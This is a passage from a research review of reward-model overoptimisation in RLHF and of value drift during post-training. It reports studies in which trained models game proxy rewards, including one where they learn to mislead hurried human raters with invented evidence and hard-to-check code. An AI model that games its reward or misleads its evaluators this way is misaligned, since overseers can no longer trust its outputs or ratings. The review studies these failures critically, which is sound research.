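|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Raters' overall error rate rose along with the false-positive rate, which shows that their judgement got worse and that they had not just become more generous to right and wrong answers alike. With the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time.

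The increases in false-positive rates are better established than the 6-point increase in approval. If two approval rates each come from 250 independent ratings, the standard error of their difference is about 4.5 points, so the 6-point increase could be due to chance. The false-positive rates come from fewer problems, probably about 100 per task, but they rose by 18 to 24 points, which is well beyond the expected noise. In the three settings, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after optimisation, so the effect did not come from a few gullible raters. The programming raters made more errors despite spending slightly longer on the optimised model's programs, 558 seconds against 540.

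The wrong outputs had become harder to recognise. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but raters found the optimised model's inventions more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The optimised programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the optimised model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all the rater's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

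These experiments separate two human valuations that coincide in the summarisation study. The first is the verdict a person gives in a few minutes, and the second is the conclusion that people reach with enough time or that a full set of tests supports. Optimisation raised only the first. If Wen and colleagues had plotted only their raters' approval, the curve would have risen and shown no overoptimisation.

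Quick ratings can also be arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Its explanation is that people often have no real preference about routine answers and give a number because they were asked to. If such ratings are merely random, a larger sample will average them out. A larger sample would not correct the QuALITY result, because the arguments pushed most of the hurried readers in the same direction.

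Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the model was rewarded only for correct answers or programs. Correctness rose, while raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. On QuALITY, raters found the explanations unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure, because the training had not rewarded good explanations. A developer who relied only on raters' quick approval could have chosen the less accurate model.

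### Was the training realistic?

The result depends on how Wen and colleagues set up the training, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the published code. On QuALITY, the policy saw only a short opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. A policy that answered perfectly whenever it could and guessed otherwise would be right only about 57% of the time. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

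Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the pattern from the original experiment, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%. They then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward model was still a general one trained on people's preferences, and optimising for its reward made the policy much more accurate when the policy was able to produce correct answers.

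According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were intentional, because human evaluators also work with limited information. This is a weak defence of the QuALITY experiment, since its raters had three minutes to search the passage, which the reward models could not see.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings, so nobody knows how often the repaired model's remaining errors would mislead people. In a further run, they kept the newer model but restored the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance without falling, which they counted as an absence of reward hacking. But Wen and colleagues were worried about approval rising while accuracy stayed flat, and only human ratings could have shown whether that happened again.

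These objections apply less strongly to the programming result, but they still apply. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. The reward also came from two easy tests, and a developer with the full set would normally use more.

The two studies suggest that a policy can learn to mislead hurried people when it is rewarded for sounding right and has little opportunity to give correct answers. It is unknown how often ordinary training creates these conditions. They seem most likely on questions where the reward model is weakest, which people can't easily check either.

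### Few human-rated curves since

Wen and colleagues had people rate outputs at only two points, before and after optimisation. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 with human ratings at several points of a training run. Recent work more often tracks training with automatic scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, tracks a reward model's score on held-out prompts every five steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) plots the score of a validation reward model against KL divergence. Such curves can reveal that a policy has exploited a flaw found only in the reward model it was trained on, but not a flaw that both reward models share.

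Performance does still sometimes rise and then fall during training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports this pattern in overall performance and attributes it to reward hacking. In *Autorubric* (2026), where a language model grades answers against a written rubric, the average score on 81 held-out prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The score on the training prompts also fell late in the run. In overoptimisation the proxy reward keeps rising, so this looks more like unstable training.

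People still help check reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several of its reward models with human judgements on held-out preference data and found between 71% and 81% agreement. Those figures are for fixed reward models on a fixed set of answers, and, as the three-answer example showed, such accuracy is a poor guide to what happens after the policy has changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns developers never to evaluate a policy only with the reward model that trained it, and lists held-out human preferences first among the alternatives.

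Few researchers publish such curves, partly because of the cost. With 1,000 ratings at each of two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference in approval is about 2.2 points, just small enough to detect a change of five points. Ten checkpoints then require 10,000 ratings, which take 500 hours at three minutes each, as on QuALITY. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 for a wrong verdict and $3 for a right one, so at their rates the ratings would cost between $15,000 and $30,000. Programs take about three times as long to judge, and a rater earned $9 for a confident correct verdict. A curve like the one for summaries also needs a separate training run for each penalty, and a single run of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on one GPU.

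A large AI company could easily afford to collect these ratings, and some may have unpublished curves based on them. Most other researchers would find it harder to pay for new ratings for each new reward model or training method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided that expense by using a larger reward model instead of human raters, so they could trace many more curves.

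## Experiments with a model standing in for human raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices and then optimised policies against the proxies. They could measure the gold model's reward at any point in a run.

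The gold model was trained on human comparisons, and the prompts were a broad mix of instructions rather than a single task. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Those models are long out of date, but Aouad and colleagues still used the design in 2026, with a gold model more than ten times as large.

### Where gold reward peaks

In these experiments gold reward rose and then fell, and two short formulas described the curves well. Both use the distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

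best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method, and both can vary with the proxy's size and the amount of data. In the first formula, α is the rate at which gold reward initially rises. In the second, it is the gain at a distance of 1, where the logarithm is zero. In both formulas, a larger β makes the decline start at a smaller distance.

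For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

The values of α and β in the table are illustrations, not measurements. In the second row for each method, β is one-fifth smaller.

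| Method | α | β | KL divergence at peak | Gain at peak | KL divergence at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.16 | 9.8 | 1.56 | 39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.32 | 70 | 2.68 | 518 |

Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the first peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers and the second among about 47,000. In reinforcement learning, the same small change in β moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 70. A developer with only a rough estimate of β would have very little idea of when to stop.

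Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, the only one of the two rewards that a developer sees in ordinary training.

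### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks when the amount of data stayed fixed. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. By the second formula, larger proxies therefore also allow more optimisation before the decline begins.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold reward as one pass, whereas a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. The researchers could not find as clean a rule for data as for model size, and Aouad and colleagues later tried to find one.

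In this experiment, the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. The larger policy therefore did not find the proxy's flaws sooner. It gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold reward as policies trained without one, so the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

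They associate the α term in the formulas with plain noise, which reduces the gain without causing a decline, as in the earlier example with normally distributed errors. They attribute the decline, and so most of β, to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

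### The same shape without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, even though DPO does not use a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the data set. As the policies moved further from the starting model, this win rate rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse.

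DPO, SLiC and IPO differ in how they treat the margin, which is the policy's implied reward for the preferred answer minus its implied reward for the rejected one. For a margin of x, the DPO penalty is −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−x))), which always falls as x grows, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. The SLiC penalty is max(0, 1 − x), so the pushing stops once the margin reaches 1. The IPO penalty is (x − 1)², so training pulls a margin of 5 back towards 1. IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which suggests that the pull back towards a fixed margin matters and that stopping the push is not enough.

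The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether a developer could have used training statistics to pick the best policy. Among models of the same size, they found no discernible relation between how accurately a policy's implied reward ranked pairs of answers and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so a bias towards long summaries was not its only cause.

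This experiment has a different weakness from the one by Gao and colleagues. People made the comparisons used for training, but GPT-4 judged the results, so a falling win rate could partly reflect differences in taste between GPT-4 and the human labellers.

### Several reward models instead of one

A flaw unique to one reward model should be easier to spot if others score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on identical data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

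Suppose four proxies give an answer a score of 3 and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give a second answer 3.5. The first answer has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Its lowest score is 3, so worst-case optimisation ranks the second answer higher. The variance of its scores is 4, and subtracting half of this from its average leaves 2, so the third method also ranks the second answer higher. A policy can exploit one faulty proxy more easily under averaging than under the other two methods.

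The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement among human raters. This imitation is crude because people disagree mostly about close cases, and the reversals apparently ignored how close the two answers were.

With best-of-n selection among up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to a decline. These percentages compare results at the end of optimisation, when gold reward under a single proxy may already have fallen from its peak. A developer who had stopped at that peak would have gained less from switching to an ensemble.

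In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably hurting performance. With a single proxy, preventing the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse. The penalty was more useful here than in the earlier experiments, which fits the warning that its effect depends on the settings.

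Coste and colleagues argue that taking the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one proxy does not overrate the answer. This condition is also the method's weak point. Their five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, so they probably shared many errors. If a data set consistently favours answers that sound confident, five models trained on it will all give those answers high scores, and the scores will show no unusual variance.

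### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to ask for new judgements about the outputs the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model every time, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term is the improvement over a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a KL divergence of 20, one round gains 1.79. The second adds 1.24, the third 0.73 and the fourth 0.52. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to the total distance.

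Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied 1,000 new comparisons each round. They repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 and ended up below zero. By the fourth round, versions that restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergences. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds for most versions, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after four.

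The best version trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far. Part of its advantage could come from quantity, since by the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first. Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the newest 1,000 comparisons. This version still did much better than the first round with the same amount of data, so its improvement must have come from comparing more relevant outputs.

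Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round worked better than continuing from the last policy. Policies that continued often failed to recover after a bad round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This matters for the formula because it assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. However, Wolf and colleagues optimised hard in each round, for 6,000 steps, whereas the formula describes a policy that takes k short steps and gets new labels before it can go far wrong. Collecting labels early may be much more effective than using them to repair a policy that has already deteriorated.

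Collecting new labels from people is expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes reusing the old ones. The method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is the probability of both answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy. If one answer has become four times as likely and the other half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 2.

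Ackermann and colleagues argue for reweighting because a reward model of limited capacity cannot reproduce human preferences everywhere. It fits best where it has the most data, which is on the starting policy's answers, and more data of the same kind would not change this. Reweighting shifts the best fit to the current policy's answers. They report that the method did significantly better than standard PPO and DPO on summaries and chatbot answers.

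The weights can become extreme. If the current policy gives every token of two 48-token summaries a probability 10% higher than before, the pair has a weight of about 9,400, and a few such pairs could dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 is a standard way to shrink them. A power of 0.1 would turn 9,400 into 2.5, but it would also undo most of the correction. Correcting the score of a rare answer that is missing from the data requires a new judgement, because no weight can do it.

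### A run with an answer key

Some tasks need no gold model because each question has a known answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The proxy reward was a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was correct. The table shows three early points in a run of 476 steps. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 that the researchers designed to detect text that merely sounds lawyerly.

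| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 test questions | Lawyerly-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.916 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.937 |

The proxy reward rose while the number of correct answers, out of 84, fell from 42 to 37 and then to 28. This decline of about 17 percentage points is suggestive, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. The result was much clearer by the end of the run, when accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% before training to 7.2%.

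The KL values are surprisingly small. If 0.00725 were the divergence for whole answers, then by the inequality behind the earlier bound, accuracy could differ from the starting model's by at most about six points. The figures are probably averages per token, or else chance accounts for much of the early decline. Comparing them directly with the KL divergences in the other experiments could be misleading.

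The final collapse in accuracy came entirely from missing answers, not from worse legal reasoning. The share of outputs containing an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards. When the trained model did answer, it was right about 23 times out of 35, or 66%, compared with 56% before training, though the sample is too small to establish an improvement.

The answers were missing because the instructions asked for them at the end, and the software cut off every output at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded additional length up to about 308 words, more than could fit within that limit. The average output grew from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of the run, by which time most outputs ended before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. Repeating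 the test with a higher limit would show whether it had.

The experiment illustrates how a training score can rise while the system becomes useless. It is weak evidence about learned value estimates, because nobody had trained this proxy on human valuations and it was a poor measure of legal reasoning from the start. The run also used only one random seed. The detection score may offer a more general lesson, that a monitor needs to measure something the policy is not already learning to maximise. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so it reached its ceiling in training and could no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

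### Models that learn from their own judgements

In all the experiments with a gold model, the labels come from outside the model being trained. Some developers instead use self-rewarding training, in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt and then grades them itself, following written instructions. Preference optimisation trains the model on many pairs of best and worst answers, and the updated model repeats the process. In meta-rewarding training, the model also compares its own judgements and learns from those it rates as better. The policy and the value estimate then change together in each round.

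Such a loop can reduce a judge's random mistakes, but it can't detect consistent differences between the judge's preferences and people's. Suppose a model picks the answer people prefer in 70% of pairs. If its mistakes are random, grading each pair five times and taking the majority gives the right choice in about 84% of pairs. Training on these majority choices could then make the model a better judge without new human labels. If it makes the same mistake every time on the other 30% of pairs, the majority is still right in only 70%, and training reinforces the mistakes.

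This second case is more worrying because the policy learns from the judge's errors. If the judge overrates flattery, the policy will write more flattering answers, and the next round's pairs will contain more of them. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the gold model could rate such answers lower in the next round, but a self-rewarding model would overrate them again.

Good evidence would require human comparisons after each round, on both a fixed set of answers and the newest model's answers. The fixed set would show whether the judge has changed, and the new answers would show whether it still agrees with people about the outputs it now grades. A benchmark score can show only whether the judge has changed. Wolf and colleagues mention earlier work that trained an evaluator on synthetic preferences over several rounds and raised its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models,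 but that work did not examine overoptimisation. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that repeated evaluation by language models adds uncertainty unless it is anchored to human judgements or task results.

### The gold model is not a person

The difference between a proxy's score and a human valuation is the proxy's difference from the gold model plus the gold model's difference from people. Gold-model experiments measure only the first. Suppose the proxy scores a summary 1 point too high because it ends with a question, and the gold model scores it 0.8 too high for the same reason. The experiment records an error of 0.2, but the proxy's real error is 1.

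The proxies can be expected to share the gold model's errors, since they learn from its choices. Gao and colleagues give the similarity between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human raters. In OpenAI's summarisation study, for example, the reward model favoured unnecessary closing questions. If such a model had been the gold standard, it would probably have scored the pleading summaries too highly, even though people could see they were bad.

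The gold model's errors may also grow as training proceeds. It was trained on human judgements of fairly ordinary answers, and a heavily optimised policy writes answers unlike those. Its scores are therefore least reliable at high KL divergences, where the experiments find the decline. They could fail to reflect a real loss of quality there, or show one that people would not notice. Making the gold model larger than the proxy adds capacity, but not data on how people judge unfamiliar answers.

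Human raters can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved, and a gold model that imitated them perfectly would also have scored it highly. Wen and colleagues could detect this kind of failure because they had correct answers and unit tests to check against, while experiments with a gold model have only that model's score.

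Gao and colleagues did not think their policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and expected that the formulas might break down for policies that could. Formulas fitted to GPT-3 models are therefore a poor basis for predicting the behaviour of much stronger models.

Human ratings rose and fell in the same way in the summarisation study, which independently supports the general shape of the curve. The specific numbers have much less support. These experiments don't show whether an ensemble would allow a KL penalty twenty times smaller when people are the judges, or whether the benefit of new comparisons would level off after three rounds. Researchers could check the results against human judgment without collecting ratings at every step. They could use the gold model to find the apparent peak, then ask people to compare outputs from that point with outputs from a much later one.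 If people preferred the later outputs, the decline in the gold model's scores would be an error in the gold model itself.

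## Measurements of a model's expressed values at successive checkpoints

A gold model gives each answer a single score, so it can miss a change in which side a policy argues for. If equally well-written cases for and against stricter immigration rules receive the same reward, a policy can switch from one to the other without affecting the reward curve. Researchers compare the positions a model takes at successive checkpoints to detect such changes. Their results also matter for value estimates, because developers use language models as judges, and a model that has come to favour one side may give arguments for that side higher scores.

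### Measuring a change of position

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. They took their questions from PRISM, a dataset for which people in 75 countries wrote 8,100 prompts. They removed factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is, but not questions about values, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and climate action.

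At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, was neutral or opposed it. The model's stance on a topic at that checkpoint was the average of these probabilities over its 250 answers, for example 0.45 support, 0.30 neutral and 0.25 oppose.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers. The labels therefore seem reliable, but "neutral" covers both balanced discussions of a question and refusals to discuss it.

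Bhatia and colleagues used two metrics. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability between the start and end of a training stage. If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the magnitude is 0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If the probability of a neutral answer peaks at 0.70, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.76, and first exceeds 0.64 after 540 of 6,000 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

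Drift time means little when the probability barely changes, since an early checkpoint may fall within the interval by chance. Small magnitudes are also uncertain, because with 50 questions on a topic the standard error of a probability can be as high as 0.07. The standard error of a change is usually smaller, since the model answers the same questions at both checkpoints.

### Early changes in supervised fine-tuning

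The largest changes came early in SFT. Bhatia and colleagues trained some models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and an OpenAI chatbot, and others on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model. On WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run took about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so the change was nearly complete at about the first checkpoint and may have happened sooner.

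The same model trained on Alpaca hardly changed in neutrality (+0.01) but became more supportive of immigration (+0.15). The data sets differ in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the 11 topics were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Most of WildChat's neutrality came from refusals, which made up 62% of a sample of 500 neutral examples. Developers use both data sets to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learned how older OpenAI models had handled contested subjects.

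Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 post, describes a similar result for much larger models. The company's interpretability team applied the usual Gemini SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining. The team compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones and cheating on a programming task. The team also examined responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly, which surprised the researchers. They do not extend the conclusion to other model families.

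This comparison covers only two checkpoints, and average rates of bad behaviour can be similar even when individual answers differ. It also doesn't show where the behaviour first arose. SFT may have passed on the effects of earlier reinforcement learning if models trained that way wrote some of the SFT examples. WildChat's refusals probably reached the Llama model in this way.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the same Google DeepMind team reports that filtering SFT data to remove undesirable behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they examined included expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date. The team discusses seven hypotheses for the failure, one of which is that examples can pass on a trait without openly displaying it.

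### What preference optimisation adds

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on about 61,000 pairs of answers from each of two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and bases the reward on an answer's average log-probability per token. They conclude that this training caused little or no value drift, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

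The explanation is plausible, but "minimal" understates the measured changes. For UltraFeedback, the probability of a neutral answer fell in all nine combinations of three methods and three topics, by 0.13 on average. Support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. These changes are smaller than the largest ones in SFT, but they are all away from neutrality, which would be unlikely if they were noise.

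To test what happens when the answers do differ in values, the researchers had another language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always the preferred one in one version of the experiment, and the opposing answer was always preferred in the other. The table averages the published changes over the 11 topics. A positive number means the model moved towards the preferred side.

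| Starting model | Preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B, after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3 3B, after WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-3 4B, after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen-3 4B, after WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 3B or Qwen-3 4B, after Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
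| Llama-3 3B or Qwen-3 4B, after Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The last two rows could belong to either model, because the paper prints exactly the same changes for both, probably through a copying error.

Preference optimisation can clearly change a model's positions when the data favour one side. The differences between methods are less clear. Bhatia and colleagues write that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT, which fits the results for the WildChat models. But after SFT on Alpaca, PPO moved the model 0.36 towards opposition, more than DPO did.

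The paper also states that DPO strengthens positions the model already leans towards but moves it only partway towards others. This fits the Qwen model, but the Llama model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. On abortion, its probability of an opposing answer rose by 0.90, with almost all of the increase coming from neutral answers. For immigration, the text gives a change of 0.46 in support when the preferred answers were opposing ones, but the paper's table shows that opposition rose by 0.46.

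The methods are also hard to compare because DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times higher than PPO's or SimPO's. Each rate follows common practice for its method, but DPO's larger changes may come partly from its larger steps. Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute SimPO's small changes to its target margin, arguing that updates fade once the preferred answer leads by that amount. But SimPO's penalty has the same shape as DPO's, shifted by the margin, so a larger margin delays this fading. In their own tests, changing the margin had little effect.

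Results on racism suggest that positions don't always change one topic at a time. When the preferred answers opposed every topic, including racism, the Llama model's probability of supporting racism rose by 0.18, slightly more than its probability of opposing it did. On most of the other topics, such as abortion and LGBTQ+ rights, the opposing answers were conservative. The model may have learned a general political leaning that outweighed the examples about racism, or GPT-4o may have had trouble classifying answers on this topic.

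### The direction of DPO's β

The β setting in DPO controls how closely training ties the policy to its starting model. Developers usually expect a larger β to keep the two closer together, but Bhatia and colleagues describe the opposite, with a larger β permitting more drift.

DPO's formula supports the usual reading that a small β allows the policy to move much further before the penalty levels off. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For DPO to give the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning a comparison, the two answers' implied rewards must differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. The log-ratios must therefore differ by 22 when β is 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β is 0.5.

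Bhatia and colleagues say that an experiment with several values of β confirmed their account. A short run could produce that result, because the gradient at the start of DPO training is proportional to β, so plain gradient descent would take smaller steps when β is small. Adam, the optimiser they name for their PPO runs, rescales gradients and would remove most of this effect. They may also have mislabelled the direction. Their account of PPO follows the usual rule that a larger KL coefficient produces less drift. Anyone hoping to preserve a model's values by lowering β in DPO should test the result first, because a lower β is more likely to increase drift.

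### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Bhatia and colleagues measured how far a model moved but had no target for how far it should move. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, supplied a target by controlling the share of each opinion in the training data. They used questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and compared pairs of groups defined by political party, education or religion. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

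They generated training data by rewording half of these questions 25 times each, and kept the other half for testing. They made 11 versions of the training data for each pair of groups. In the party data, the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with Republican answers making up the rest.

The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. One path used only SFT, and the other four followed SFT with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, a model generates several answers to each prompt (eight in this study), and training makes the answers that score above their average more likely. For most tests, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the last stage started with a model that had little preference for either group.

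The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first group's majority answer, excluding questions on which it matches neither group's. The amplification score is how much more one-sided agreement is than the training data. For example, after SFT on data that were 60% Democratic, the Llama model had an agreement score of 0.72 on reworded training questions, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

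The next table averages amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90% that favoured one side. A model that always chose the answer more common in its training data would score 25 points.

| Training path | Questions reworded in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
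| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions that appeared in training in reworded form, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. On new questions, the models still moved in the same direction as the mixture but usually by less, so average amplification was negative. Amplification on the reworded questions persisted when Liu and colleagues added five times as many general-knowledge questions to the SFT data, and when they started from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

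### Did the models really exaggerate the mixture?

Part of the amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. If a model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, it has reproduced the mixture perfectly. But its most probable answer is always Democratic, so its agreement score is 1 and its amplification is 40 points.

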